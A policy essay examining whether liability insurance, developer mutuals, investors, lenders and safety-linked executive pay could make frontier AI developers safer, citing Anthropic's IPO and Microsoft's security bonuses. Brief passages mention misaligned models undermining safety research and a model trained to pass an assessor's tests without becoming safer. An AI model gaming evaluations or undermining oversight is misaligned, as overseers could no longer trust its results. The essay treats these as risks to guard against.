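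Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the very damaging WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, US cyber insurers paid out only about $32 in claims for every $100 they collected in premiums. This is consistent with Schwarcz and Wolff's view that crude prices can keep insurers solvent but don't reward security.

### Whether the terms would be large enough to matter

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit. At the higher rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, if insurers were willing to sell that much.

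Suppose an AI developer expects a new model to bring in an extra $1 billion a month. Its insurer wants another month of safety tests before the release and threatens to raise the $200 million premium by 20 percent, or $40 million, if the developer refuses.

| Choice | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Release now and pay the surcharge for a year | $40 million |
| Delay the release by a month | $1 billion |

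The developer would earn back the surcharge in just over a day of sales. The surcharge would have to be 25 times as large to make the delay worthwhile on its own. A surcharge could still give the developer enough reason to adopt a cheap safeguard, such as a $10 million monitoring system.

Refusing cover would be a much stronger threat, as it is at nuclear plants, but only if the law or the developer's customers required insurance.

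AI developers sometimes accept expensive delays. In November 2026, Sellers reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and wanted mandatory checks on AI. The price of insurance is unlikely to explain a decision of that size.

### Trout's proposals

Trout wants the government to create a need for insurance, since the market has not. In the 2024 paper, Trout borrows from the Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear liability, to propose a special rule for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers could define such an event by the cost of the damage, the type of technical failure or threat, or what it harmed, such as a power grid.

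The developer would then be liable even if nobody could prove it was careless. It would be the only party liable, so victims would not have to work out whether to sue the developer or the business that used its model. Its liability would have a limit, to keep insurance affordable. Trout wants the limit well above what the developer could pay, but suspects that raising it far beyond $200 billion would lead developers to do less rather than take more care.

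Trout would make insurance for this liability compulsory, partly because the developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. A large premium would make that developer pay now for a disaster it considers unlikely. Trout expects insurers to study how catastrophes could happen, inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules, but does not think they could replace government regulation.

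In the 2025 paper, Trout explains why the details of a requirement would matter so much by comparing one that would probably achieve little with a better one.

| | Weaker requirement | Trout's preferred requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small and frequent | Specific catastrophes |
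| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Catastrophes | Insurers may exclude them | Insurers must cover those the law names |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including a captive | Only financially strong insurers, and no pure captives |

Under the weaker requirement, insurers would compete for many small customers, wait for claims and spend little studying any one developer. The largest developers would buy coverage from their captives, the insurers they own. A $2 billion policy for a single developer would justify studying that developer much more closely, because one claim could seriously hurt the insurer.

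Trout expects commercial insurers to refuse to sell much more than $500 million of this cover. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear plant owners did with NEIL. If developers didn't form one, the government could make insurance companies form a joint pool, which would probably charge more. Trout prefers the mutual because it would return its surplus to its members and could use their technical experts.

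The best evidence for concentrating on catastrophes comes from pollution. Trout cites studies in which insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seemed to reduce harm. But inspectors already know to look for leaking tanks, and insurers have done badly with disasters they hadn't foreseen. After the September 11 attacks, for example, many stopped selling terrorism cover. Trout proposes making insurers search for new threats in advance, but this would help only with the threats they found.

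Deciding what counts as a Critical AI Occurrence could also take years. After the NotPetya attack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024. CSIS recommends that any federal program for AI catastrophes define in advance which events count and who decides.

The law professor Mark Geistfeld objects, in an abstract that LexBlog reproduces, that strict liability makes society pay twice to insure the same injury. A victim's health insurance may already cover the injury, and the company's liability insurance then covers it again, which raises the price of the company's products. His objection is stronger against strict liability for every AI accident than against Trout's proposal, which applies only to catastrophes and near misses.

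Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, which would benefit if more companies bought AI insurance. Trout finished the research for the 2025 paper before joining, and AIUC did not fund it. The proposal also does not obviously promote AIUC, because a mutual with a monopoly on catastrophe cover would leave little room for a start-up in that part of the market.

### A mutual of a few rivals

Even people who doubt that insurers can regulate an industry accept that mutual insurers often do it well, so much of the disagreement is about whether AI developers could run one. They would have some of the advantages nuclear operators have. They understand the technology, and a serious accident at one company could bring public anger and strict rules for all of them. They could also share the cost of safety research that no company wants to fund alone because its rivals would benefit. The Institute for Law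 & AI notes that liability alone is a poor solution to that problem.

If AI developers pooled their liability, each would owe a large share of any payout because the pool would have so few members. The nuclear industry spreads its second layer of liability cover, about $15 billion, over 95 reactors. Five AI developers would each have to contribute $3 billion to reach the same amount.

Suppose these five developers each pay a mutual $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover. The mutual has $1 billion at the end of its first year, and the table shows what happens if it then has to pay one claim or five.

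| | One developer has a $2 billion loss | All five have a $2 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Shortfall | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| Extra payment from each member | $200 million | $1.8 billion |
| Each member's total payment, with its premium | $400 million | $2 billion |

The mutual works well if one developer has an accident. If all five do, each pays in $2 billion and gets $2 billion back, which leaves it no better off than without insurance. This could happen if someone found a way around safeguards that all five used. A storm or a fire is unlikely to damage every nuclear plant at once, and NEIL prepares for two accidents that each exhaust a policy's limit. An AI mutual would probably need reinsurance or a government guarantee for the largest losses.

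Making only the developer legally liable would simplify one part of the problem. If one developer's model failed at 10,000 businesses, the mutual insurer would face one huge claim from one member instead of claims on thousands of separate policies. The damage would be no smaller, but the mutual would know whose safeguards to check.

A small membership also reduces moral hazard. If an insurer has five equal members, each eventually pays a fifth of its own claim. Its four rivals pay the rest, so they would want it inspected.

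Developers should not do the inspecting themselves, though. Trout suggests that they could lend engineers to the mutual, as utilities lend staff to INPO, but those engineers could learn a rival's secrets. If the mutual suddenly doubled one developer's premium, rivals might also guess that the developer had built a much stronger model. The mutual would therefore need permanent staff who could not work for a competitor for some time after leaving, and it would have to keep individual premiums confidential.

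The members would also have a conflict of interest that nuclear utilities mostly avoid. When one developer is about to release a model that will take customers from the other four, those four would gain if the mutual found a reason to delay it, even if the model were safe. At other times, all five might prefer weak standards, because strict ones would slow them down. The mutual would be more credible if its staff applied published standards and the members had no vote on individual cases.

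Antitrust law adds to the difficulty. According to Trout, the McCarran-Ferguson Act protects insurers from much of federal antitrust law but does not permit boycotts. The mutual would therefore need clear safety reasons to use its strongest threat, refusing to cover a developer. An agreement among rivals about when each may release a model could also look more like a cartel than insurance. Trout thinks the government could help just by signaling that it would not challenge a mutual.

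The hardest difference to overcome is who suffers the loss. NEIL covers its members' own property and lost output. When a turbine breaks, the owner knows roughly what it is worth, and the other members understand the damage because they own turbines too. An AI mutual would mostly pay for harm to outsiders, who might number in the millions and live in many countries with different courts and compensation rules. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) examines this problem.

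A mutual that compensates outsiders can save money by preventing accidents or by defeating claims. Under ordinary negligence law, it might benefit from low safety standards, because courts often judge a company's conduct against normal practice in its industry. If the mutual paid for research that led one developer to adopt a better safeguard, victims could accuse the other four of negligence for not having it. Trout acknowledges this problem and gives it as a reason for strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it followed normal practice.

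ANI is therefore a closer model than NEIL for this kind of insurance, because it pays members of the public. But commercial insurers own ANI, and the Price-Anderson Act had already taken away most of the operators' defenses.

Developers could instead start with a mutual that covered only their own losses, such as revenue lost when they have to withdraw a dangerous model. This would be closer to NEIL's outage insurance. A developer would lose less money by withdrawing a model, so it might do so sooner. But it could also take less care before release, unless the mutual inspected the model first or left the developer to bear a large part of the loss.

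### Laws that could change the picture

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given insurers more to cover by making some developers liable for harm from their models, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, focuses on disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that SB 53 limits financial penalties to $1 million. A frontier developer doesn't need insurance to pay a penalty of that size.

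Several newer proposals would give insurers better information through independent verification organizations, which are government-licensed private bodies that check AI systems. CSIS supports this approach, but its analysis received funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea.

Connecticut has passed such a law. From July 2027 the state can license up to five of these bodies in a pilot program, and a company that passes a voluntary check can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. California's SB 813 would go further and limit liability for certified systems. Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in early August 2026, would have courts presume that a company was not liable for the kinds of harm a verifier had checked. A victim could overcome this presumption only with strong evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as lying to the verifier.

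These laws could help an insurer recognize a careful company, but they would also reduce the company's need for insurance. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $2 billion in damages. An insurer would need about $20 million a year to cover the expected cost. If legal protection cut the chance to 0.2 percent, the expected cost would fall to $4 million a year, and the insurer could not offer a safety discount larger than that without losing money.

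The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers could look for a lenient verifier, because they would choose and pay their verifiers, as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar the verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The share ban would remove one conflict of interest, but a verifier would still want the developer to hire it again.

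The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that members of Congress released in June 2026, would make these checks compulsory for large frontier developers. Developers would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year and repeat the check every six months. Each violation could cost them up to $1 million a day. An insurer could ask to see the verifier's findings before offering cover, and would learn more from them than from a questionnaire. For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, which could affect some state rules that insurers might otherwise use.

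California's elected insurance commissioner could act without waiting for Congress. CSIS suggests that the commissioner encourage insurers to charge less for AI systems that pass a recognized check, or to restore coverage they had removed. That would reward the many businesses that buy ordinary policies in the state but have little effect on a developer that insures itself.

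## Whether investors and compensation committees could do so

A large AI developer can manage without much insurance, but it still needs money from investors. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, it offered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. If safety concerns had made buyers offer 5 percent less, the sale would have raised about $4.7 billion less, which is more than 100 times the $40 million surcharge in the earlier example of an insurer trying to delay a release.

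Investors could therefore put far more pressure on a developer than insurers could, if they wanted to. Compensation committees control much smaller sums, but they can direct that money to the few people who decide when to release a model.

### What Anthropic's shareholders can demand

Shareholders can demand information. A company that sells shares to the public must describe what could hurt the investment. Anthropic's first public filing used 93 of its 335 pages to describe these risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's.

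Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also told them that its models do a growing share of its safety research, that misaligned models could undermine that research, and that it may become less able to measure how aligned its models are (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The length of these warnings is weak evidence of how safe the company is. Buyers can sue over a materially misleading prospectus, so a company has a reason to list every danger, including those it handles well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing understates the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Either way, an investor could not use the warnings to decide whether Anthropic is safer than OpenAI.

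The warnings did not deter buyers. Two weeks after they became public, Anthropic still expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It sold them for $83. Buyers might have paid more for a company without these risks, but no one can observe that price.

Shareholders normally also have votes. At Anthropic, the votes that matter belong to other people.

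| Holder | Power |
|---|---|
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of the general vote |
| The seven founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the general vote, which decides three of the seven board seats |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one special share | Elects and removes the other four directors |
| Employees other than the founders | Vote on a few specified matters |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote on their special class of shares, except where the law requires one |

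According to the filing, public shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote, "regardless of how they vote". *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one exception, which applies when most of the founders cannot agree. Their share of the vote is then split in the same way as the public shareholders' votes. The founders also lose that share if the group holding it has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

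Going public reduced investors' formal power at Anthropic. Before the listing, one of the seven directors represented investors who held a class of preferred shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founders' share now carries the right to fill every seat that the Trust does not.

The Trust is the closest thing Anthropic has to an outside overseer with real power. It has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company, and in October 2026 the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman. The Trust can replace most of Anthropic's board itself, whereas INPO had to persuade the utility's board when it wanted new leaders at Peach Bottom.

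But the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Its governing agreement is not public. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees side with them, and thinks the trustees look better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

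An unhappy shareholder could go to court. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue to enforce this duty if they hold at least $2 million of its shares, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. Winning would be hard, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision that they had no personal interest in and that a sensible person could approve.

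Weak shareholders could even be good for safety if most of them would vote for faster development. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and pressure from employees and investors brought him back four days later. An independent review found that the board had fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not over safety, so investors did not overrule a safety decision. But the episode showed that investors and employees could defeat a board that had the legal right to act.

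OpenAI has since given its overseers more formal power. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. But the Foundation owns 26 percent of the business, and many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

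### Shareholder votes at the technology giants

Shareholders of Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have voted on proposals about AI. These proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore one even if it passes. None of those below passed.

| Company and year | Request | Approximate support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 21% |
| Meta, 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 17% |
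| Alphabet, 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 18% |
| Amazon, 2024 | Create a board committee on AI | 10% |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on how it obtains training data | 36% |

The totals for Meta and Alphabet understate support among other investors, because the founders hold so many of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of the votes at Meta. If he voted against the proposal, more than 40 percent of the remaining votes were in favor. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its 21 percent is a fairer measure of investor support.

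Of the five proposals, the one on training data did best, and copyright lawsuits over that data already threatened to cost AI companies money. None of the five was about losing control of a model or a model helping someone build a weapon. Investors seem more willing to ask about losses that could appear in next year's accounts.

Even a minority vote can prompt a company to publish more, since management dislikes explaining why a fifth of shareholders want a report. But companies can now avoid such votes more easily. In November 2025, Securities and Exchange Commission staff said that for the coming proxy season they would stop ruling on most disputes over whether a company could leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot.

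### Whether investors lose when a developer is unsafe

Most arguments for investor pressure assume that carelessness is bad for returns. That depends on what else the investor owns.

In this example with invented figures, a developer worth $1.5 trillion can release a model two months early. The early release would add $100 billion to the developer's value, of which $80 billion would come from rivals that lose customers. It would also add 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would make the developer worthless and cut the combined value of all other companies by $1.8 trillion. One investor owns 1 percent of the developer and nothing else. An index fund owns 1 percent of every company.

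| Effect of releasing early | Owns only the developer | Owns the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the developer | +$1,000 million | +$1,000 million |
| Loss on its rivals | $0 | –$800 million |
| Expected disaster loss on the developer | –$300 million | –$300 million |
| Expected disaster loss on other companies | $0 | –$360 million |
| Total | +$700 million | –$460 million |

The first investor would favor the early release unless it raised the chance of disaster by more than 6.7 percentage points. The index fund's threshold would be 0.6 points. Neither calculation includes harm to people who own no shares.

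Anthropic's prospectus supports the index fund's view. It warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Utilities founded INPO because they shared the same kind of risk.

Real investors have so far behaved more like the first one. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares Anthropic's safety ratings with its valuation. SaferAI cut the company's risk management score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026, the month it dropped its pledge to pause, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. By May its valuation was $965 billion.

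Fast-growing revenue probably explains most of that rise, and the valuation might have grown even faster with better ratings. But a falling safety score apparently did not stop Anthropic from raising as much money as it wanted.

Investment analysts pay attention to governance, but for reasons that would matter to investors even if the company never had an accident. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and thought the filing could move the score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. The open questions included whether the founders would have control and whether the Trust would keep its status.

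A large index fund has few ways to act on its broader interest. It cannot easily refuse to buy a company in its index, its votes count for little against those of founders, and pressing one developer to slow down may only help another. It would do better to support rules that bind every developer, which would protect its investment in all of them.

### Lenders and credit rating agencies

A lender has more reason than a shareholder to dislike a gamble, because the most it can get back is its money plus interest, however well the developer does. Suppose a bank lends a developer $10 billion, a hasty release makes default 2 percentage points more likely, and the bank would recover half its money in a default. The release would cost the bank an expected $100 million and earn it nothing.

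The bank could charge one percentage point more interest for a year, or it could write conditions into the loan, much as NEIL wrote INPO's grade of 5 into its policies. For example, the developer might have to get an outside assessment before each major release, show it to the bank, and repay the loan early if it concealed a serious incident. Lenders already use similar conditions to limit borrowers' debts, and a developer that needed the money would have to take them seriously.

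Anthropic does not urgently need a bank's money. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion when it filed, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private share sale. But *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz estimates its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The cash and the sale proceeds together would cover less than a third of that total. If revenue disappointed, lenders could demand much more.

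Anthropic's suppliers are the companies best placed to set conditions, but they have mixed motives. Broadcom supplies Anthropic's computing equipment, has offered to finance some of the payments, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and still offers up to $10 billion in further financing, subject to conditions. A supplier could stop a careless developer faster than a bank could, by withholding chips. But Broadcom earns more when Anthropic uses more computing power. Google sells competing models, so if it demanded a delay on safety grounds, Anthropic could reasonably suspect that Google wanted to help its own products.

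Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, can influence a developer through the interest rate it pays, but they can't give it orders. If a lower rating raised the interest rate on $50 billion in bonds by half a percentage point, the developer would pay another $250 million a year. In the earlier example, where a new model brought in $1 billion a month, a delay of about a week would lose the same amount. Avoiding the extra interest would be enough to justify better monitoring or security, but hardly a long postponement.

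The agencies also tend to react late. In 2019 Moody's lowered its outlook for Equifax, a company that keeps consumers' credit records, partly because of the cost of a huge data breach in 2017. An agency could act earlier if it had a trustworthy safety grade.

Government rescues could make lenders less cautious. Trout calls the weaker incentive to take care when someone expects a bailout "charity hazard." If lenders believed that the federal government would never let a leading AI developer collapse, they would charge it little extra for taking risks. A rule that made lenders bear losses before taxpayers did would restore some of their caution.

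### Microsoft's security bonuses

No frontier developer is publicly known to tie its executives' pay to a measure of AI safety. Anthropic's latest share grants to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and president, Daniela Amodei, depend partly on their staying at the company and partly on its stock market listing, according to KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, promised Elon Musk shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it settles a million people on Mars.

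The nearest precedent concerns cybersecurity at Microsoft. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. A federal review board concluded in April 2024 that the company's security culture was inadequate. The next month, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in June 2024 that from July, one-third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on security. The board's compensation committee would judge each leader's performance. If individual performance makes up 30 percent of a bonus, security makes up 10 percent. That would be $750,000 of chief executive Satya Nadella's $7.5 million target bonus. His total pay that year was $79.1 million.

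For the year that ended in June 2024, before the new rule began, Nadella asked the committee for a smaller bonus because of the security failures. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million, a cut about seven times the amount at stake under the new rule. His total pay still rose by 63 percent, because most of it came in shares.

It is hard to tell whether the bonuses made Microsoft more secure. In April 2025 the company reported that five of its 28 security objectives were nearly complete and that it had made significant progress on 11 more. That July, hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organizations, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft's first fix had been incomplete. One attack does not prove that the bonus policy failed, since some of the code was written long before the policy began. But Microsoft's own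 committee judges its executives, and outsiders have no independent grade to check that judgment against.

The best argument for the policy is that it reaches every senior leader, including those who run products and would otherwise leave security to specialists. A sales or engineering chief who has to account for security once a year may assign more staff to it, even if little of their pay depends on it.

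### A bonus against a founder's stake

The founders of an AI developer would notice a bonus even less than Nadella would. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns between 231 and 244 million shares (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). At the offer price, 240 million shares are worth about $19.9 billion.

Suppose Anthropic's board offered one founder, who holds about 240 million shares, a $3 million bonus for meeting a safety target. A rise of 1.25 cents in the share price would add as much to the value of the founder's stake. On its second day of trading, Anthropic's stock closed $5.91 above the offer price, a gain of about $1.4 billion on that stake.

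How large a bonus would have to be depends on what caution costs.

| Cost of a delay to the company | Founder's loss on 240 million shares | Founder's loss on the 20% not pledged to charity |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in profit | $14.5 million | $2.9 million |
| 1% of the share price | $199 million | $40 million |

The last column matters because each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, although the pledge is not legally binding. For a founder who keeps only the other 20 percent, the $3 million bonus would just offset the personal loss from a delay that cost the company $1 billion. The bonus would have almost no effect on a founder who feared that a delay would let a rival take the lead.

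Shares would be a more powerful tool than cash. In February and July 2026, Anthropic promised Dario and Daniela Amodei each about 2.9 million new shares, worth about $244 million at the offer price. If the board had made half of those shares depend on safety, each founder would have had about $122 million at risk. A 1 percent fall in the share price would cost a founder more than that on their whole holding, but a third of that on the shares they mean to keep.

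A large stake also gives a founder reason to be careful, because a disaster could wipe it out. This is the best reply to the worry that founders care only about growth, and it is partly right. But the public's losses in a disaster could far exceed the founder's stake, which is the most the founder can lose.

Founders who plan to give away most of their money are probably not working mainly for money. Missing a safety target might still embarrass them if the company had to publish the result, much as a bad grade embarrasses utility executives at INPO's annual meeting. A bonus could have more effect on hired executives, unless they own so many shares that the bonus is small by comparison.

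### A hypothetical safety bonus

In this hypothetical pay plan, a hired executive who runs model releases earns $18 million a year. A quarter of that, $4.5 million in shares, depends on safety.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of the safety problems found by an outside assessor that the company fixes on time |
| Payout | Nothing at 60%, everything at 100%, in a straight line between |
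| Assessor | An outside group with full access, which directors who own no shares hire for five years |
| Timing | The company holds the shares for four years before handing them over |
| Serious incident that the executive reports within 72 hours | Executive loses that year's safety shares |
| Serious incident that the executive conceals | Executive loses all the safety shares the company still holds |

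The measure rewards work that managers are tempted to postpone, and that managers at Davis-Besse did postpone. It also avoids the NRC's old objection that tying money to grades would discourage employees from speaking up. Suppose the assessor finds 40 problems and the company fixes 36 on time, or 90 percent. The executive would earn three-quarters of the safety shares, about $3.4 million. If an employee then revealed another problem and the company fixed it on time, the score would rise slightly, to 37 out of 41.

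An executive could exploit that rule by having staff report trivial faults. Reporting and fixing twenty of them would raise the score to 56 out of 60, or 93 percent, and earn the executive another $375,000. The executive could also leave the hardest problems unfixed. The plan would still pay $3.4 million even if the four unfixed problems were the only serious ones.

Counting each serious problem as five minor ones would help prevent both tricks. With 36 minor problems fixed and four serious ones left, the score would be 36 out of 56, or 64 percent, and the executive would earn only about $480,000. But the executive could then gain $2.9 million by persuading the assessor to call the four problems minor. Directors without shares should therefore choose the assessor, and the contract should run for years.

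The company could also train a model to pass the assessor's tests without making it safer, or hide a worrying model from the assessor until January. The assessor could guard against the first by checking fixes with new tests that the company has not seen. The plan could discourage the second by counting every refusal of access as an unfixed serious problem. Neither measure is a complete solution, and the second fails if the assessor does not know that a model exists and so never asks for access.

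The most dangerous way to game the plan would be to hide an incident. After four years like the first, the company would be holding about $13.5 million of the executive's safety shares. Reporting an incident would cost the executive $3.4 million, and getting caught hiding one would cost all $13.5 million. An executive who considered only the money would therefore hide an incident only if the chance of getting caught were below about 25 percent. Whistleblower protection and a longer holding period would both raise that chance, and the longer period would also cover failures that take years to appear.

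An executive at an AI developer usually owns shares, which already reward growth, and a safety bonus would offset part of that incentive. If the executive had no other incentives, the multitask argument would be a good reason to prefer flat pay, since it shows how a bonus for one kind of work can draw effort away from another. Even as an offset, a bonus tied to a badly chosen measure could divert effort from risks the assessor never looks at.

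The remaining difficulty is finding a board that would adopt such a plan. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which let such companies do without an independent compensation committee. But the Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and those four could attach a safety condition to every new share grant without a vote by the founders or public shareholders.
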